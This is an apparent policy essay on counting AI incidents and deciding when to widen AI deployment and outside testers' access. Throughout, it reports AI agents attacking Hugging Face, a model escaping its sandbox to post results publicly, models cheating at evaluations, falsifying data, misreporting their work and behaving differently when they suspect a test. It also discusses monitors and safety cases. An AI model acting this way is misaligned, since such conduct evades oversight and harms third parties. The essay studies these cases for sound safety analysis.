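Most public counts of AI incidents come from news stories. The AI Incident Database (AIID) gathers press coverage of AI failures and combines reports of the same event into one entry. In a retrospective on the AIID website, its founder calls the database the world's standard measure of real-world AI harms. But Daniel Atherton, one of its editors, told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents, that the database receives only some of that coverage, and that the rising count partly reflects closer media scrutiny.

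*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. OpenAI's products are used and written about more than most, though they may also be more dangerous.

There is also no standard for what counts as one incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which collects public reports of failures by AI agents, gives a whole malware campaign one record however many people it affects. Under that rule, the July attack on Hugging Face could be a single record, though about 700 agents took part. One research site supplies the largest share of the registry's entries, and companies with good disclosure programmes show up more often than secretive ones. The registry warns against using its counts to estimate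 how often incidents happen or how risky a company's products are.

Developers could count far more precisely than outsiders could. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that public databases lack activity logs and details of the system and its tools, all of which developers can collect for their own products. But if developers keep these records private, outsiders can't check their analysis.

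### News reports against official records

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well the AIID's news-based count tracks an official one. They chose driverless cars because California makes companies that test them report every collision within ten days. The AIID had 75 relevant incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, described in 565 reports. The researchers compared its monthly totals from January 2019 onward with collisions reported to the California DMV. The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV had up to 22 collisions.

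The correlation between the two counts was 0.123, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none. One count therefore accounts for only about 1.5% of the variation in the other (0.123 squared). Allowing for slow news coverage raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

Public health officials often have to act on unreliable case counts, so they classify the phase of an outbreak instead of relying on exact numbers. Abraham and colleagues adapted this idea to AI, with six phases:

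- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated, a persistently high rate
- endemic and mitigated, a persistent but lower rate
- rare and mitigated

They assigned each month a phase based on the level of incidents and whether it was rising. The phases from the news and the official record matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two classifications achieve, was (15.3 − 9.7)/(100 − 9.7), or 0.062, which is close to none.

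The Cruise case shows that incident records can diverge. After California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, the company's reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose slightly over the following six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to the press coverage.

Some of the mismatch between the AIID and DMV records may reflect what each one covers. The AIID incidents come from several states and include Teslas with a human supervising, while the DMV collisions come only from California's permit holders. The DMV's record was also incomplete, because until April 2026 companies with a deployment permit didn't have to report their crashes to it.

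The low kappa partly reflects how few incidents the AIID contains. It had none in 46 of the months compared, so those months were classified as "no evidenced occurrence", a phase that never appeared in the DMV data. Even if the two datasets had matched in every other month, agreement would have been only 46% and kappa about 0.40. The study gives the comparison period as 85 months, but January 2019 to February 2025 is only 74, so its exact agreement figures need checking.

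Mileage data were available only from December 2020 to November 2024, so most of the study compares counts rather than rates. In that period the AIID recorded 39 incidents and companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate per mile appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but the fall in the rate wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.274).

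These problems make the exact figures doubtful, but it would still be unwise to infer collision trends from a news database that lists no collisions in more than half of the months.

### Counting stars

No official record of deepfake incidents exists, so Abraham and colleagues needed a substitute for exposure. They used stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site where users star projects to bookmark them or show approval. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools, halving each star's weight every 24 months to allow for ageing software. They also adjusted for press attention, using Google searches for the word "deepfake".

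The AI Incident Database lists 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. After adjusting the counts, Abraham and colleagues found a jump in March 2022 and 43 months of higher risk from then on. The unadjusted count didn't surge until 2023. The researchers conclude that deepfakes had become a persistent problem a year before the raw numbers showed it.

Stars are a poor measure of use. One person may star a tool and never open it, while a criminal may make thousands of fakes without starring anything. The eight projects also leave out commercial services. The researchers still found a shift from low to high risk when they repeated the analysis with half-lives of 6, 12 and 24 months, but this only varies how fast stars lose weight and doesn't test whether stars track the number of deepfakes people make.

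In the last eight months of data, incidents reached 13.2 a month, the highest level in the study, yet the adjusted risk was close to its historical average because the star index had grown so much. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really fallen or the denominator had simply grown faster than the number of incidents, and a better measure of exposure could change the answer.

### Should experts decide?

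Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistics alone can't determine the phase and that a panel of experts should interpret them. As a demonstration, they read the driverless-car reports themselves. They excluded Teslas, concentrated on California, and picked out Waymo's first incident in February 2016, a Cruise incident in June 2022, and the Cruise crash of October 2023. In a conference abstract, they say that expert reading "recovers regime boundaries the statistics miss".

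Experts know things that a monthly count leaves out, and these help a government choose a response even when it can't measure the rate of incidents. For example, a regulator can order an identifiable company to take its cars off the road, but nobody can recall deepfake software that strangers have already downloaded.

The driverless-car exercise is weak evidence that experts can find the right phase, though. The study describes no independent panel, and the researchers already knew the outcome of the events they were interpreting. The nearest breaks in the DMV data came six months before the first of the two Cruise incidents and two months before the second. The researchers also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that incidents depend mainly on miles driven. A regulator deciding whether to widen a permit can't assume that. The researchers acknowledge that their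 reading identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. A better test would give several experts the news reports for an unfamiliar industry and have them record their answers separately before seeing the official record.

Such judgements are in demand. Abraham and colleagues report that an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as a default business model, and that four days later a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

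### What the law makes developers report

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Act also requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report theirs to national authorities, but the Digital Omnibus has postponed those rules. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious.

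The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform in use, and the code of practice for general-purpose models asks for similar monitoring. A company might collect usage figures, but according to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the Act nor the code specifies a method of analysis. Two companies could therefore comply while using different denominators, or none.

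California's law is easier to check because the reporting form is in the statute. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of the following:

- somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this leads to death or injury
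- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this

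The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the number of sessions, tasks or test runs the developer had completed. The statute doesn't limit the form to the required items, so the state could presumably add a question about these numbers.

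The incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the state must begin issuing annual anonymised summaries by 1 January 2027. Without exposure data, readers won't be able to tell whether a rise from two incidents to four means models have become more dangerous.

The threshold for reporting is also high. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI has since called for the law to require monitoring, during training and testing, for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would reveal more incidents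 but doesn't mention counting test runs. Calculating an incident rate requires both counts, which AISI had when it reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

Mengesha and colleagues describe New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, as similarly narrow, covering only a handful of frontier developers and events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. They mention no duty to report usage alongside those events.

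### What companies publish

Developers most often publish numbers of users. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures Mengesha and colleagues collected. In October 2025 OpenAI also published a figure much closer to a safety measure, saying that around 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 850 million users, that would be about 1.3 million people a week. Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026.

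Mengesha and colleagues used these numbers to estimate how often chatbots in the United States responded badly to people seeking support about suicide or self-harm. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, took the 18% who were in the United States, and used web traffic to scale up the count to include other chatbots. They then applied the 0.15% figure to every week of 2024 and 2025, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in the first year and 12 million in the second.

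For the numerator, they used OpenAI's tests of how its models respond in such conversations. They estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that. This gave about 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad conversations rose by about two-thirds, but use tripled, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%.

The incident databases gave very different totals. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases because a few described large groups of people. The OECD's similar monitor of news stories had 77 matches for 2025, which fell to three incidents with four victims once the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The numerator for the same year and question could therefore be 4, about 100,000 or 4 million, depending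 on the source.

The estimate of 4 million is probably too high, because OpenAI ran its tests on conversations it called "challenging" and its models presumably did better in easier ones. The estimated improvement also depends on OpenAI's tests of its own models being a fair guide to every chatbot. Mengesha and colleagues tried to allow for this by giving each number a rough margin of error and running a simulation. It gave a 59% chance that use was growing while the harm rate fell, a 10% chance that the harm rate was rising while use held steady or grew, and a 32% chance that the data couldn't settle the matter.

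Estimating agents' exposure this way would be harder still, because a weekly user may run one agent or a hundred. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting audit data directly from the organisations that use AI systems, including records of failures caught before they took effect. Many developers already charge by the token and log their agents' actions, so they could supply at least two of the six denominators with fairly little extra work. They would still have to agree on what counts as an action, and someone outside each company would have to check the logs.

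## What evidence can decide a stage when no incident rate exists?

Even without an industry-wide denominator, a company can calculate an incident rate within a trial it designs by fixing the tasks, the users and the number of runs, then counting what goes wrong. Developers and regulators can also borrow stopping rules from clinical trials, watch for minor failures, extrapolate from small samples, or simulate the danger. None of these methods shows how often a general-purpose model will cause harm in ordinary use, but each can support a narrower decision.

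### A denominator made by the stage

Suppose testers give an agent 1,000 tasks from an agreed list, once each, and count the runs in which it does something they hadn't authorised. The list defines what counts as a task. If there are no such runs, the 3/*n* bound puts the rate below 0.3% for tasks like those on the list.

OpenAI did this on a larger scale before it released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes 54,218 tasks that employees had given to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI restored each conversation up to its final turn and had both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra produce that turn, while another AI model simulated their software tools. A monitor then graded the severity of each model's behaviour. Severity 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

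| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 or higher | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks where the model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated | 2.8% | 9.6% |

If both models were equally likely to get a serious flag, a split as uneven as 73 to 34 would happen less than once in a thousand trials. Because both did the same tasks, the comparison doesn't depend on task size.

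This is decent evidence for replacing Sol with Astra in similar work, or for letting employees do more of it. A million more such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags at Astra's rate, so OpenAI could plan how many people it needs to review them. Neither model got a severity 4 flag, which is for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. But 54,218 tasks without one only put the rate below about 1 in 18,000, which is not very low for a product that may handle millions of tasks.

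The rate stops applying once the tasks change, and the public won't use Astra the way OpenAI's programmers use Codex. The replay was also imperfect. A judge model asked to pick the real conversation from a pair chose Astra's replay 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Leaving out the tasks where either model mentioned being evaluated made little difference, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, since OpenAI says Astra is harder to monitor. A company that picks its own tasks can pick easy ones, so somebody else should draw the sample.

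### Stopping rules

Researchers running a clinical trial check the results before it ends so they can stop early if the treatment is harming patients. Each additional check raises the chance of a false alarm. If a treatment has no effect and the researchers apply an ordinary 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. *Group sequential* designs limit this chance by fixing the number of checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each. With five checks, a significance threshold of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

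Someone testing AI agents may want to check the results after every run, and newer methods based on *e-values* allow this. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the hypothesis is false.

Suppose the testers can tolerate an incident in 1% of runs but would be alarmed by 5%. They start with a score of 1. After each run, they multiply it by the probability of that result at a 5% rate, divided by its probability at a 1% rate. An incident multiplies the score by 5 (0.05/0.01), and a clean run multiplies it by about 0.96 (0.95/0.99). They halt when the score reaches 20. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives the guarantee behind this rule, Ville's inequality. If the hypothesis being tested is true (here, that the rate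 is 1% or less), the chance that the score ever reaches *c* is at most 1/*c*. So the testers have at most a 5% chance of halting a system whose true rate is 1% or less, however long the trial lasts and however often they check the score.

| Incidents so far | Halt if the latest one came by run |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 47 |
| 4 | 87 |
| 5 | 127 |

The testers can reverse the rule to decide when to open a gate. They bet against the hypothesis that the rate is 5% or more, so each clean run multiplies the score by about 1.04 and each incident divides it by 5. Reaching a score of 20 takes 73 clean runs if there are no incidents, and each incident adds about 39 more. A single test at a planned end would need only 59 clean runs, so being able to check the score at any time requires 14 more.

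*Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) shows that this kind of test is equivalent to Abraham Wald's much older sequential probability ratio test without the lower boundary for accepting the hypothesis. In simulated trials, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) found that a group sequential rule was more likely than this kind of test to detect a real effect, though the reverse was true when researchers monitored the trials continuously.

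In AISI's July tests, Mythos 5 had nine unsanctioned runs out of 43. Applying the 1%-against-5% rule would have stopped testing by the third unsanctioned run, whatever order the runs came in. But AISI found the unsanctioned runs only when it reviewed the records afterwards, so nobody could have updated the score during testing. A stopping rule works only if someone checks each run before starting many more.

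Statisticians have begun to adapt these tests to AI. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) covers audits in which the auditor picks the next test based on earlier results. But *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reported that, as of April 2026, nobody had used these statistical tests to judge whether evidence is sufficient for governance. Developers use blunter rules, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing an alert. The monitoring required for that rule adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

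A blunt rule is right for severe events, because nobody should wait for a third break-in at a real company before acting. The running score is more useful for minor events, which will sometimes happen even in an acceptable trial.

### What drug regulators do without a denominator

Once a drug is on sale, regulators collect reports from doctors and patients who suspect a side effect. They don't know how many people took the drug or how many problems went unreported, so they compare the drug's reports with those for other drugs. Suppose liver damage appears in 40 of the 400 reports about one drug (10%) and in 2% of the reports about all other drugs. The *proportional reporting ratio* is 10% divided by 2%, or 5. A common rule of thumb is to investigate a ratio of 2 or more if at least three reports about the drug mention the side effect and chance is an unlikely explanation.

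A regulator could do the same with AI agents. If deleted files made up 10% of the reports about one agent and 2% of the reports about other agents, that would justify asking the first agent's developer for logs.

If deletions made up a larger share of one agent's reports than of its rivals' reports, that wouldn't justify letting more people use the rivals. The ratio of the two shares doesn't show how common deletions are, and it might be high simply because the agent causes few other problems. An agent five times worse than its rivals in every respect would have a ratio of about 1 for every kind of failure. News coverage can also bring in a rush of reports about one kind of failure, as it seems to have done for driverless cars after the Cruise crash.

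### When do minor failures predict serious ones?

A minor failure is a useful warning if a serious one would have the same cause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. A few months before publishing it in July, OpenAI had begun limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one exercise, the company told the model to post its results only on Slack, an office messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated test environment, then posted the results publicly on GitHub because the exercise's own instructions said to. Earlier models had given up in the same situation.

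The harm was trivial, and other participants in the exercise copied the idea. But the break-in at Hugging Face also resulted from persistence and a hole in the environment. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It reports that better performance on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use, and it restored limited access.

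On 20 July OpenAI said it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since then. The same day, it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The clean record covered employees' use of one model, but the attack happened during a security test, so an early warning in one setting had not prevented the attack in the other.

The Codex replay gives some support to the idea that minor and serious failures move together. From Sol to Astra, flags at severity 1 or 2 fell by 30%, and those at severity 3 fell by 53%. If the ratio of serious to minor flags had stayed fixed, there would have been about 51 serious flags instead of 34, so the minor flags predicted the direction of the change but not its size. Flags for credential searches became more common, against the general trend. The same monitor graded both levels, so any blind spot it had would affect both.

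According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least sometimes in its cyber evaluations, and GPT-5.6 Sol tried 12.6% of the time. If every model cheats, only the frequency can distinguish a safer model from a more dangerous one. But different tests can rank the same models in opposite order. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation of a similar situation, described below, Astra did considerably worse than Sol.

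Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wasn't reassured by the drop to zero. In a comment quoted by the AI news site Transformer, he called it a sign of "whack-a-mole", in which a developer fixes particular behaviours and leaves the underlying drives in place. The same problem affects any indicator that developers train against. A failure that OpenAI discovers by accident is some evidence of the model's general tendencies, but once OpenAI has trained the model to avoid that failure, a good score may be only weak evidence about the next one.

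A bad score is easier to trust than a good one, because a developer has no reason to train a model to look worse. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it exceeded its authorised scope in tests. The model had also become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, according to an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems relayed in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI didn't wait for either tendency to hurt anyone, which seems a reasonable use of a leading indicator.

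### Forecasting rare behaviour

A test with no failures still contains information about how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to predict what will happen when a model gets far more requests than anyone can test.

A language model's answers vary, so the same request may get a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of the dangerous answer the request's *elicitation probability*. They estimate it for each test request, either by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability the model assigns to a particular answer. Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of requests will usually include some with even higher ones.

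One method predicts how fast the highest elicitation probability rises as the number of requests grows. It converts each elicitation probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Under fairly general conditions, the highest scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so the method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it.

For example, suppose the top 1% of test requests have elicitation probabilities of at least 1 in a million (10^−6), and the top 0.1% have at least 1 in 10,000 (10^−4). Making the group ten times more selective shrinks the exponent by a third. If the pattern continues, the threshold is 10^−2.67 for the top 0.01% and 10^−1.78 for the top 0.001%. A developer should then expect about one request in 100,000 to have roughly a 1 in 60 chance of getting a dangerous answer, even though a test of 1,000 requests found nothing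 much worse than 1 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts of the risk at 90,000 requests, based on 900 requests, were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, forecasts for the single worst request were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. Forecasts that are too low matter most because they could lead a developer to open a gate too soon.

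Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and forecasting how much longer deployment can continue at low risk. Such a forecast could help set the size of a stage. A developer might use one to go from 1,000 requests to 100,000, then make a new forecast. The paper's experiments covered increases of up to about a thousandfold, whereas popular models get billions of requests a day.

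The forecast also assumes that future requests will be like the ones in the test. That is plausible when a developer uses a sample of last month's ordinary use to forecast next month's. But attackers change their requests when the first ones fail, and Jones and colleagues leave that case to later work. A new tool or a new kind of customer would also break the assumption.

Cost is another obstacle to testing agents. Outside testers who can't see a model's internal probabilities have to repeat each request many times. This is cheap for short answers, but the median agent run in one recent AISI exercise cost $168. At that price, repeating each of 1,000 tasks 100 times would cost $16.8 million.

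### Simulated trials

A simulation lets testers watch a model do something they couldn't allow on a live system. Before Astra's release, AISI tested it in simulations of difficult security tests in which internet access appeared to be open by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, and the classifiers that would normally block attacks were off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

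These rates depend heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card gives earlier AISI figures of 60 in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was in bounds, and 2 in 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. Even the lower rate would mean about 40 attacks in 10,000 runs, so clear instructions can't replace blocking internet access.

AISI sees simulation awareness as the main limitation. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake and sometimes spotted actual mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes nobody can get hurt, 29.2% is too high an estimate of the danger. But a model can also hold that belief wrongly, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems it described as simulated.

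A model can also look safer when it is aware of being tested. In Apollo Research's tests on a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra also mentioned being evaluated in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long OpenAI's settings let it think. Apollo had only three days, and concluded that such low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence either way.

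A bad result in simulation is therefore a good reason to keep a limit, but a good result only weakly supports lifting one. OpenAI released Astra to its first customers on the day it published AISI's 12% figure. It could cite the classifiers meant to block such attacks, which AISI had switched off. Safety then depends on those classifiers rather than on the model's own behavior.

Simulations are better at showing what a model *can* do. In December 2026 AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while Sol always failed. A few runs can establish that a model succeeds nearly every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs show with 95% confidence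 that the success rate in that exercise is at least 78%.

The result still applies only to that network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network had no security staff to respond to an attack, and that a configuration mistake let the models start with more access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

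### Safety cases

A developer who wants to move to the next stage will have several of these kinds of evidence, each with different gaps, and can combine them in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to a given context, so an argument that a system is safe in a closed simulation doesn't carry over to the live internet.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four arguments that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe:

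- it isn't capable of causing one
- outside controls would stop it
- it can be trusted not to, even though it could
- other AI systems, which have earned credibility as advisers, judge it safe

Zero Energy makes the first argument hard to use for Astra when the risk is cyberattacks. Tests of isolation and monitoring support the second argument, and tests of whether the model stays within its scope support the third. The third argument is much weaker if the model can tell it is being tested.

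On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before starting frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior people, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and that any of them could veto the run. The executives in charge of training would answer for it in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

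The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment. It quotes OpenAI calling safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. In August, OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs. This order is sensible, but the large run may produce abilities that none of the smaller ones had.

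Combining safeguards in one argument also makes it easy to overstate their total strength. Suppose a model's isolation, its monitor and its training to stay in scope each fail 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in 1,000 attempts. If the same trick defeats all three, they could fail together once in ten attempts. A reviewer should therefore ask for tests of the safeguards together, such as a supervised escape attempt with the monitor running.

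By November OpenAI had gone further than its September guidelines. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to customers, with a safety review before each move. It says the company has introduced safety cases and now believes frontier training should have no live internet access. The reviews are real checks, but most of the reviewers work for the company that wants to move to the next stage. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee their decisions. Zvi wasn't sure the September plan would be enough, but thought carrying it out in full would be a huge improvement on current practice.

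At the start of December, OpenAI proposed a similar gate for the whole industry. Each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed an agreed level of capability. At the first level, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the models. OpenAI suggested basing the levels partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. It also left open who would enforce the limits.

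## How could outside testers' access be widened in stages, and where would that fail?

OpenAI's proposed gate won't mean much unless someone outside the company checks that its safeguards are adequate. Outside testers could do this, but in 2026 developers decided what testers saw, and some of the agents under test reached far more than anyone had intended. A staged scheme would need separate limits for the testers' access and the agents' access.

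### Five levels of tester access

| Level | Who has had it | What the developer can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Anyone with an account | The account |
| Early version | Government institutes and specialist testers | The final version |
| Safeguards removed | AISI; Anthropic and OpenAI, in part, for each other's models | Training data, transcripts, its own test results |
| Internal records | METR at OpenAI | Particular records, periods and staff |
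| Staff-like embedding | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised it | In principle, nothing that an ordinary researcher there can see |

The developer can refuse access at every level, even to government testers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both institutes as voluntary.

People who test the public product don't need special permission, but they have little protection. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports on a workshop where many speakers wanted legal protections for outside AI testers, like those already given to people who look for flaws in ordinary software.

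Early access is common for major models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors early access to its o3 model. But an early version may differ from the public release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

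Some testers get a model with its safeguards removed, as AISI did in July. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

Even when outside testers can use a model without safeguards, they learn little about how its developer trained and used it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version isn't enough. A misaligned model could do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it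 wants to do embedded evaluation, but the break-in at Hugging Face supports the argument. One of the models involved was unreleased, and OpenAI had let the test continue despite warnings.

### What became of the September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) says the accord includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that nobody had settled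 who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

The companies soon began arguing with the evaluators over what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew could decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve the full text.

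On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
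| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

This is much more than outsiders usually get, but it isn't what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning, many transcripts from past runs, and safety case documents. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and can request redactions.

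Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

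Some employees may be reluctant to talk to assessors. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings may make other staff less candid with an assessor.

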